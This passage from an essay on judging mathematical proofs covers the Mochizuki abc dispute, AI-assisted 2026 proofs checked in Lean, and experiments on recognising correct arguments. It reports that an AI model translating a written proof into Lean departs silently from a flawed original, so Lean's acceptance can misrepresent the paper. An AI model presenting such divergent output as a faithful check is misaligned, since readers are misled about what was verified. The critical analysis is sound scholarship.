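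In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto posted a claimed proof in four long papers that depended on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), his reputation led many mathematicians to assume that the proof was sound and that they only needed to catch up. They found this very hard. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions, followed by brief proofs to the effect that the result follows from the definitions. Mochizuki refused to travel abroad to explain the theory. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not bring acceptance, according to *easy as abc* (2022).

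By the end of 2017, nobody outside what the mathematician Brian Conrad called "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for the proof, even off the record. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) also quotes Frank Calegari, who wrote that mathematicians hesitated to say there was a problem because they couldn't point to a definite error. These professional number theorists were in much the same position as Fantl's amateur, who finds no flaw in an argument but doubts that this means much.

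In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the claimed proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. *Why abc is still a conjecture* concludes that there is no proof. Scholze and Stix place the problem near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12 and consider it too severe for small changes to fix.

One can follow the objection in outline without knowing the theory. Let H measure the size of the numbers involved, and let d be a quantity that depends, roughly, on which primes are involved. The proof also uses a prime number that grows with H, but 11 is convenient for illustration. If one leaves out small error terms, Corollary 3.12 then amounts to

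−3H/11 ≤ 3d − 3H

Adding 3H to both sides gives 30H/11 ≤ 3d, so H is at most 1.1 times d. A limit of this kind is what the conjecture requires. The last term, 3H, is the average of five terms, which are 3H/11 multiplied by 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Scholze and Stix argue that these multipliers should not be there. Without them the average is just 3H/11, and the inequality becomes

−3H/11 ≤ 3d − 3H/11

This reduces to 0 ≤ d, which is true but places no limit on H.

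The two sides of the inequality come from separate copies of the number line, so comparing them requires conversion rates. As with currencies, a chain of conversions that ends where it began should return the original amount. Scholze and Stix reject the multipliers because they found that including them changes that amount. On the last day, Mochizuki told them that the conversions agree if one allows for a certain blurring in the theory. They answered that the blurring needed would be large enough to make the inequality useless.

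To make this point, Scholze and Stix left out most of Mochizuki's theory, and they admit that someone might accuse them of removing the interesting part. They say that during the week he could not convince them that the simplifications were illegitimate. Mochizuki replies that they treat different objects as the same, and so have refuted only a simplified version of his proof. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi disagrees with both sides. He thinks Mochizuki never clearly proved that there are many different structures of the kind the proof needs. In his view, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that there can't be many, and his own work supplies them.

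RIMS's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, but the other editors said he took no part in the decision. *Latest on abc*, by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes Scholze as saying his judgement had not changed. In *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*, Woit writes that he had heard the editors knew of the objection and did not intend to explain why they had rejected it. Publication seems to have changed few minds. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* says that most of the field considers the conjecture open and the theory flawed, and that hardly any experts still want to comment.

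### Trying to formalise the disputed step

Two groups are now trying to formalise the theory in Lean. One is Project LANA, which began work in autumn 2023. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (March 2026) made the project public. It has ties to both sides, since its core members include Hoshi as well as Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had earlier led the formalisation of a difficult proof of Scholze's.

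The project gave an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still find it unclear how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In particular, they say that the original papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same quantity are "tautologically equivalent". This is close to where Scholze and Stix found their problem. The members are suspending judgement on whether there is a gap, because they can't rule out that they have failed to understand the argument deeply enough.

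Mochizuki is leading the other effort, with Hoshi and others. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he says that the logic of the theory is rather simple and that Lean is mainly valuable for communicating it without misinterpretation. He plans five stages, starting with the disputed step. In April 2026 his group was early in the first stage, and the code was not ready for public release. He calls the code "skeletal" and describes reorganising the theory into black boxes. If such code treats the contested parts as assumptions, Lean can confirm only that the corollary follows from them. Critics could accept that and still dispute the assumptions. The code would settle the matter only once the later stages had proved them.

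### Why experts agreed in only three cases

No mathematician can check every result they build on. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes how they rely instead on authors they know and journals they trust. Mochizuki's strong reputation led people to spend years on his papers, but it didn't help them understand the disputed step. A journal eventually accepted the papers, but this did little to convince people who suspected its editors of favouring him, because they could not see the referees' reasons.

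The other three proofs were hard to check mainly because there was so much to check. Specialists understood the methods and could agree on what would count as a mistake, so they could reduce the chance of an unnoticed error by dividing up the groups, writing a second program or spending years on formalisation. With Mochizuki's proof, the main disagreement has been about one step that both sides have studied closely. More people could check the rest of the papers without bringing the two sides closer to agreement about that step.

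The abc conjecture was also much harder to re-prove independently. Robertson and his colleagues gave up reading the four-colour proof but could still build their own because they understood its plan. Outsiders have had trouble understanding Mochizuki's plan well enough to build a proof from it, except perhaps for Joshi, whose version is itself disputed.

In late 2020 Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his theorems because, as de Moura quotes him, he had "some small lingering doubts" and thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details. A team that included Commelin and Topaz had confirmed the part that worried him most by May 2021, with minor corrections, and finished the rest in July 2022. De Moura says the team did this without fully understanding the whole proof. Scholze could explain each step precisely enough for others to encode it, whereas the LANA team has so far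 been unable to get such an explanation from Mochizuki's papers. People can therefore use a proof assistant to check a proof they don't fully understand, but somebody has to understand each step well enough to write it down.

A simpler possible explanation is that the first three proofs were correct and Mochizuki's is not. In that case, the experts were right not to accept his proof, despite his fame and its publication. If his proof is correct, the community rejected a great theorem because it could not follow the argument. Most mathematicians would bet that his proof is wrong, but the history alone can't settle the question.

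Most of those mathematicians have not worked through Corollary 3.12 either, so they are novices here in Goldman's sense. They can still draw an inference from how other experts have responded. To use invented figures, suppose that 95% of correct proofs by well-known mathematicians convince at least one outside expert within five years, and that 30% of flawed ones do. The lack of any such endorsement by the end of 2017 would have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.70, or about 1 to 14, against the proof, though a theory as unfamiliar as Mochizuki's might well need longer than five years. This is the kind of evidence an outsider has, and it comes from readers' reactions rather than from checking the step itself.

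Four cases are too few to show which of these substitutes for checking matters most, especially since several changed together. Hales, for instance, had cooperative referees, familiar methods and eventually a formal proof, so we can't tell what would have happened if one of these had been missing. All four cases are also famous, partly because the theorems mattered enough for people to spend decades on them. An ordinary long proof may get one or two tired referees and never be checked again. Nor can we use a list of accepted proofs to measure how often experts agree on a false one, because nobody yet knows which of them are false, and a list made in 1889 would have included Kempe's.

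## AI-produced proofs of 2026 and what computer checking settled

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about fluids, both as a paper and as code for the proof assistant Lean. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as code and passed its checks before anyone could explain it in prose. Readers of Mochizuki's papers had the opposite problem, since nobody had yet managed to put his prose argument into code. AI systems did much of the work on both 2026 proofs. Both concern Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

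### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize problem asks, roughly, whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Proving A or B would show that smooth solutions always exist, in unbounded space for A and in a space that repeats itself for B. Proving C or D would show that smooth solutions can break down, in unbounded space for C and in a repeating space for D.

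OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time, though its energy stays finite. One can always choose a motion that becomes infinitely fast and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too. OpenAI's proof uses a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up so that the largest terms in the equations nearly cancel, which keeps the force smooth.

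By OpenAI's account, a group of about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community ran the code, hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built, and it passed.

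Superinteressante adds that mathematicians are debating whether the proof answers the original question. The official wording of C and D allows an outside force, so a proof with one is enough. A breakdown without any force would be a stronger result, because zero is also a smooth force. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed such a breakdown on 20 November in a separate 79-page paper. On 25 November Hindustan Times reported that the paper's repository still lacked a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. Outsiders can't finish checking the proof without it, so their claim then had weaker support than OpenAI's.

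### A proof its finder had not mastered

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how closely one can estimate the number of primes below a given value.

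On 20 November, the day of the fluids paper, Alpöge also posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), they had begun in earnest on 6 October and made the main breakthrough on 15 November. Alpöge chose the approach, but Mint (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude's suggestions included how long to make a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

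Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics and warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". For those parts, he was in the position of someone hearing an argument he could not have produced.

He published 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary paper. Newspapers also reported a 250,000-page written version, until he explained that this had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

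### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed on his blog four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has checked. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports them as whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, answered them in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full.

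Buzzard's question about the statement is one of statement fidelity, or whether the statement proved in code is the one people meant to prove. If it isn't, a flawless proof can be worthless. Suppose a programmer defined zeta by the infinite sum alone. The sum does not converge when the real part of s is 1 or less, and Mathlib gives such sums the value 0, so 1/4 would count as a zero and the hypothesis as coded would be false. If the programmer then considered only numbers where the sum converges, the hypothesis would be true simply because zeta has no zeros there. Lean would accept a proof of this version, but the proof would not help answer Riemann's question.

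Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Mathlib's version is a single line stating that if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library gives zeta an arbitrary value there. Alpöge did not write this line, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether the theorem yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a test that a subtly wrong definition would probably fail.

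The Hindustan Times reported on 25 November that nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming the statement of either proof released on 20 November. This was already wrong for the Riemann proof, because the joint statement of 21 November had certified "both the statement and the proof". The newspaper may well have been right about Alpöge and Buckmaster's fluids paper, which the joint statement did not cover.

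Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export, a file that lists the raw steps of the proof. To check whether the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the communities wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that this statement is identical to that of Alpöge's theorem. His library also proves a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the tools matched all five of the library's main theorems to their intended statements. But such tools can't check whether an intended statement is the right one, and the communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis.

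The Navier–Stokes statement is harder to judge because it needs many more definitions. OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes the theorem for unbounded space as the claim that, for some smooth starting motion and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. If the code defined bounded energy so strictly that no moving fluid could have it, a theorem of this form could be true for an uninteresting reason. The repository includes instructions for checking the proof with one of the comparison tools used for the Riemann proof. Proving in Lean that OpenAI's version of C implies Google DeepMind's would also make a mistake in either version much less likely, unless both teams had made the same one.

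### Could all the checkers be wrong?

Buzzard's question about flaws in Lean is a practical one. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The false proof exploited a function that extracts part of a string of text. When the requested position is extremely far along, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the result was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

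The fault was outside the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would also have shown an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiler. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland found that the main theorems of the Riemann library depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the library can't have used this trick. OpenAI's fluids code runs on a version of Lean that includes the fix.

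Sutherland and others also ran checkers that do not share the official kernel's code. Nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 modules, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation. The checkers read the export rather than the original files because Lean files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious one might interfere with the check.

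The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. On 22 November, Sutherland's log still listed his run of that kernel on the full export as unfinished, so the communities were presumably relying on someone else's run. This matters little because the other checkers had already finished.

These checkers could still share a mistake if their programmers had misread the same rule. This risk makes con-leche and another checker, con-ron, especially useful, because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound. One still has to assume that the program runs as written.

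Understanding AI concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs. The statement they checked could also contain a mistake, though that is unlikely in one much-reviewed line. Sutherland puts the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero", and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct. The referees of Hales's proof took four years to reach a similar figure.

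A novice without a large computer has to take these people's word for the results. That takes much less trust than believing Claude or Alpöge about automorphic forms, because dozens of people obtained the same file, and any of them could have become famous by showing that it failed.

### The code and the paper

Most mathematicians will read OpenAI's paper rather than its code, and a proof in Lean does not show that the argument in the paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) dispute that the code verifies the written argument, though they accept that it shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error.

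One of their examples uses the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

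A model translating a written proof into Lean code revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. If the written proof has a gap, the model can succeed only by departing from it. Lean does not detect this because it checks the code against the theorem, not the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in an estimate for undoing a certain kind of differentiation. OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of the answer using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the code uses m + 5, which gives a weaker result. The paper's argument breaks the input into waves. With each extra derivative of the input, the contributions of high-frequency waves shrink by one more power of the frequency, and undoing the differentiation removes one of those powers. In two dimensions, the contributions have a finite sum if more than two powers remain. Four extra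 derivatives leave three powers, so the paper's sharper estimate looks right, but the code proves only the weaker one.

The other departure matters more for anyone who wants to learn the method. To prove a breakdown, OpenAI has to rule out a second solution that starts the same way and stays smooth. Both the paper and the code do this by showing that any two such solutions must be equal. But they use different quantities to bound the difference between the solutions, and the paper relies at one point on a published theorem that the code avoids. Checking the code therefore can't confirm that the paper applied this theorem properly.

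OpenAI says the repository contains formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. These mismatches contradict that description only if it covers every lemma, not just the main theorems. Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the paper needs the same scrutiny from referees as any other proof. They also argue that no program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because working out what an ambiguous passage means can be harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. However, their result concerns all possible texts, and people can still compare one paper with one library line by line, though this is slow.

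### Certified without being understood

The Riemann proof had no paper to compare with the code, and mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released it in that state. Brian Conrad, who had earlier remarked that few people outside Mochizuki's circle vouched for Mochizuki's proof, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof one did not fully understand. An author normally explains a proof, but Alpöge left much of that work to others, at least for the time being.

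Frank Calegari defended Alpöge with an image borrowed from the mathematician Daniel Litt, of a library that holds every possible book. He said Alpöge had taken the right book off the shelf without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. The image is fair to Alpöge's modesty but makes the feat sound easier than it was, because finding the right book in such a library is the whole difficulty. Calegari also wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

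Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so the certificate mostly confirmed what mathematicians already believed. Maynard said they had really wanted to know why it was true. They had hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere, and a list of valid steps does not identify those. Buzzard has made a similar complaint about Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof mathematicians already understood. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents formalised the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who leads a project to do the same by hand, compiled the code and said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

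Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, calls part of what is missing the "penumbra" of a proof, meaning the knowledge that surrounds it. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes how someone who spends months on a problem tries many approaches that fail and learns why they fail. Such an author knows which steps are central to the argument and which are technical details, and writes accordingly. The penumbra resembles the plan that Hamami and Morris think a reader must reconstruct, but it also includes the plans that failed. A checked library contains neither the plan nor the failed plans unless somebody writes them in.

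People can sometimes supply an explanation afterwards. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model. It counted 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without them could contain errors. Understanding AI reported 706 results and Superinteressante 377, perhaps because they counted different things. One 49-page manuscript proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page. That is the sort of thing Maynard was asking for, though a summary is not a full proof. Alpöge likewise expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary, and the Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the methods.

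### The prize and a human-written rival

On 22 November the Clay Institute's website still described the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute's prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide. The prize therefore can't come before late 2028, however many checkers accept the code. The delay is little evidence of whether the proof is right, since the same rules would apply to a proof that every number theorist had read and believed.

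Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced another proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted in about 900 pages without AI assistance. Masullo had shown the draft to other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished writing it, and in late November they were still working through it. Even a careful reader could easily miss a mistake in a draft that long.

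If Masullo's argument is correct, its readers may learn why the hypothesis is true sooner than people who study the 17 million lines of code in Alpöge's proof. Alpöge's proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but it can't help readers decide whether his argument is correct, because the bad factorisation also led to a true conclusion. Only experts who read Masullo's 900 pages can find out whether he has made a mistake of that kind.

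## Experiments on recognising a correct proof or solution

To test whether people recognise a correct argument, psychologists pick short problems with known answers that most people get wrong, show people a correct argument, and count how many accept it. Masullo's draft can't yet show how well mathematicians judge proofs, because nobody knows whether the draft is correct.

### When truth wins

*Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) calls a problem intellective if it has a demonstrably correct answer within a mathematical or verbal system. Groups that discuss such problems often follow a pattern called "truth wins", in which the group adopts the answer of a member who has understood the problem, even if everyone else began with a different one.

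Whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the people as well as the problem. For Laughlin and Ellis, the group member with the right answer must have enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the other members must be able to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it. A novice judging a better reasoner's solution may not meet this last condition, and experiments are needed to find out who does.

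In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. No letter behind the 4 could break the rule, but a vowel behind the 7 would. In Moshman and Geil's *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), 70% to 80% of participants solved the task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone.

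A group could adopt a correct answer without anyone judging an argument, if the members with the right answer were also the most confident and the others followed them. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that few researchers had watched groups at work, so it was unclear how often the members with the right answer demonstrated it.

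### One printed argument

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) had 42 students in Paris solve three short problems and then read a printed argument from an earlier participant instead of hearing one in person. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they adopted it in 18 of 40 cases. When students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, they kept their answer in all 35 cases.

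The next experiment used a logic problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

The correct answer is yes, but most people choose "cannot be determined" because they aren't told whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Either way, a married person is looking at an unmarried one, although nobody can tell which pair it is.

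Of 215 people who tried this online, 19 gave the right answer for the right reason, and 166 gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. After reading one correct argument for "yes", 65 of the 166 changed their minds and 101 kept their wrong answer. Of the 65, 62 could then explain the answer correctly. So 9% of people found the argument themselves, and 37% of those who made the usual mistake could recognise and restate it once they had read it.

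Among the 166, the half who were more confident in their wrong answer were about as likely to change their minds (42%) as the less confident half (36%). About a third of the 166 had chosen the top of the confidence scale, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about".

Trouche and colleagues also had students at Neuchâtel solve the problem alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students analysed, 22% had the right answer alone and 63% had it after discussion. All 11 groups with a member who had solved it alone adopted the right answer, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. Of the 55 students who ended with the right answer, 31 then solved two new problems. The answer to one was "cannot be determined", so students could not solve both just by answering yes.

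### Would they have accepted a bad argument?

These figures show that many people can recognise a good argument they had failed to find. Measuring their sensitivity also requires knowing how often they accept bad arguments. The people who resisted every bad argument had already solved the problem, so they were not novices at it.

One follow-up experiment comes closer. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at someone who is also married, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer. They showed people the old arguments, including the one for "yes". Only 1 of 26 people switched to "yes", compared with 21 of 50 who saw the same arguments with the original question. Dividing 42% by 4% gives a likelihood ratio of about 11, but the true ratio could be very different because the 4% is a single person.

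The bad argument was also easy to spot, since it ended with an unmarried person when the question was about two married ones. A clever advocate would hide the flaw better. Still, the experiment shows that people weren't responding only to the argument's confident "if she is, if she isn't" form.

### Passing the argument on

People who have been convinced can often convince others. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) divided 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25 and gave them the bat-and-ball and Linda problems. In six groups, students could discuss the problems with their neighbours, while in the other six they could only show each other their answers. In the groups that talked, the right answer spread even when only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 members had started with it. Seeing other people's answers without discussion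 did not speed up progress. In one discussion group, nobody started with the right answer, and the group never reached it.

In an online experiment, Claidière and colleagues showed people an argument for "yes" in the Linda problem, asked those it convinced to write their own, and showed the new arguments to other people. After eight rounds, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. The researchers passed on only complete, correct arguments, which helped keep the quality up. But people could also reconstruct the argument, not just copy it. In a separate test, some saw only a fragment, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". Of the 26 people convinced by a fragment, 18 wrote out the full argument, including the missing steps.

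When Claidière and colleagues told participants, without giving an argument, that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes", nobody switched to that answer. When the experimenters said that "yes" was correct, 39% of those with the usual wrong answer accepted it, and when they added an argument, 78% did. But 15 of the 40 people who accepted it when given an argument could not give a complete argument afterwards. Some of them had probably taken the experimenters' word for it, so a count of changed minds would overstate how many people had understood.

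Claidière and colleagues use a simple model to work out how far a correct argument would spread in a large population. Suppose 10% of each generation find the argument alone, and everyone else hears one argument from a random member of the previous generation. If half of those who hear the correct argument understand it and can pass it on, the share p of people who have it settles where

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p

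This gives p = 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. If everyone hears three arguments instead of one, the share rises to about half, because one good argument among the three is enough. The model assumes that a bad argument never undoes the effect of a good one. That held for the Linda problem, but Alexander's experience with theories of ancient history suggests that it doesn't hold everywhere.

### Problems on which truth loses

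Trouche and colleagues also tested 151 French schoolchildren, aged about ten, on three arithmetic problems. On two of the problems, a child with the right answer convinced the group in 14 of 15 cases. On the third, the right answer prevailed in only 8 of 13 groups.

The third problem was a version of an old puzzle about a horse trader. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, since he spends $140 and receives $160. People often say $10, because he seems to lose $10 when he buys the horse back for more than he sold it for. The children with the right answer had good reasons for it, but Trouche and colleagues suggest they may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. It may also matter that adding up the payments shows that the answer is $20 without showing what is wrong with counting the $10 loss, which leaves a listener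 with two plausible arguments and no refutation of either.

Some problems require a concept that nobody in the group has. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave children a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. A point at the edge of a turning record moves faster than one near the centre, though both go round in the same time. The children did worse after discussing the problem. Stanovich and West (1999) found that arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments against it for problems about base rates, such as how common a disease is before anyone takes a test.

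Trouche and colleagues say that such results do not show that people are bad at recognising good arguments, because untrained participants cannot be expected to discover Bayes' theorem for themselves. This is a fair defence of human reasoning in general, but a novice listening to a superior reasoner will often lack the concepts the argument needs, so these failures may be a better guide to the novice's position than the Linda problem is.

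### Students who judge proofs

In the puzzle studies, people mostly had to choose between answers. A reader judging a proof, by contrast, may already know that the theorem is true and has to decide whether the argument establishes it. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates, who were studying mathematics or preparing to teach it, four short arguments written by other students, only one of which was a proof. The theorem, as Weber (2008) states it in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, was that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

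Here is one way to prove that if 3 divides the square of a whole number n, then 3 divides n. If 3 does not divide n, then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. Its square is 9k² + 6k + 1 or 9k² + 12k + 4, and both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 3 does not divide n².

A tempting bad argument starts by supposing that n = 3k. Then n² = 9k² = 3 × 3k², so 3 divides n². Every line is correct, but the argument proves that if 3 divides n then 3 divides n², which is the converse of the theorem. A reader has to compare the argument with the theorem to see the problem. Some students in this study and in later research accepted a proof of the converse as a proof of the theorem.

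Without help, the eight students judged the four arguments no better than chance. Selden and Selden report that the students tended to focus on surface features, and that some objected to mistakes in a part of one argument that didn't affect whether it was a proof. Eight students is a very small sample, but Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), cite a similar result for proofs in real analysis and studies in which schoolteachers accepted invalid arguments. They also describe a 2010 study by Weber in which successful undergraduates seemed to know roughly what a proof was, since they seldom thought that examples could prove a theorem, but many still accepted invalid deductive arguments.

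If readers accept good and bad proofs equally often, their acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1, compared with about 11 for the Linda problem. This is probably partly because all four arguments supported the same true theorem, so the students could not identify the bad ones by their conclusion. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone can check an answer by adding up the prices, much as one can check the proposed factors 83 and 97 by multiplying them.

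### How mathematicians read proofs

Selden and Selden say that mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. Two who disagree often go through the proof together, adding detail until they agree on the fuller version or find a mistake they can't fix. To test individual judgements, Weber watched eight mathematicians read proofs, including the four that the students had read. All eight agreed about two of these four, one disagreed with the rest about another, and two disagreed with the rest about the remaining one. According to Weber, the mathematicians sometimes tested a doubtful step with examples or informal reasoning instead of proving it rigorously.

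*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether to accept a short calculus argument as a proof. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Apparently they held a different standard for what a proof may leave out, rather than having just overlooked a flaw. A novice who learns that an expert accepts a proof may therefore need to know which standard the expert applied.

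In the 2012 study, Inglis and Alcock recorded where students and mathematicians looked while judging proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas and other surface features. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines. According to Oxford University Press's blog, they did this especially where the proof left a justification unstated. In the proof about 3, for example, a reader has to notice that "9k² + 12k + 4 leaves a remainder of 1" needs a reason, work out that the expression equals 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, and check that this is right. The eye movements show that the mathematicians spent more effort on the places that needed this work, but not whether anyone did it.

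*Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) lists three strategies that mathematicians describe using when they read published proofs: relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read the proof, reading line by line, and reading in modules. In modular reading, a mathematician divides the proof into large pieces and asks whether they fit together to give the theorem. This resembles the grasp of a proof's plan that Hamami and Morris describe.

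Some mathematicians also say that they skim a proof for the big picture before reading the details. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians reading whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming. This does not refute Thurston's view that mathematicians rely mainly on ideas, since a reader can form an overview while reading slowly. But it is a reason to be careful with evidence from mathematicians' own experience, including Thurston's.

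### Producing arguments and judging them

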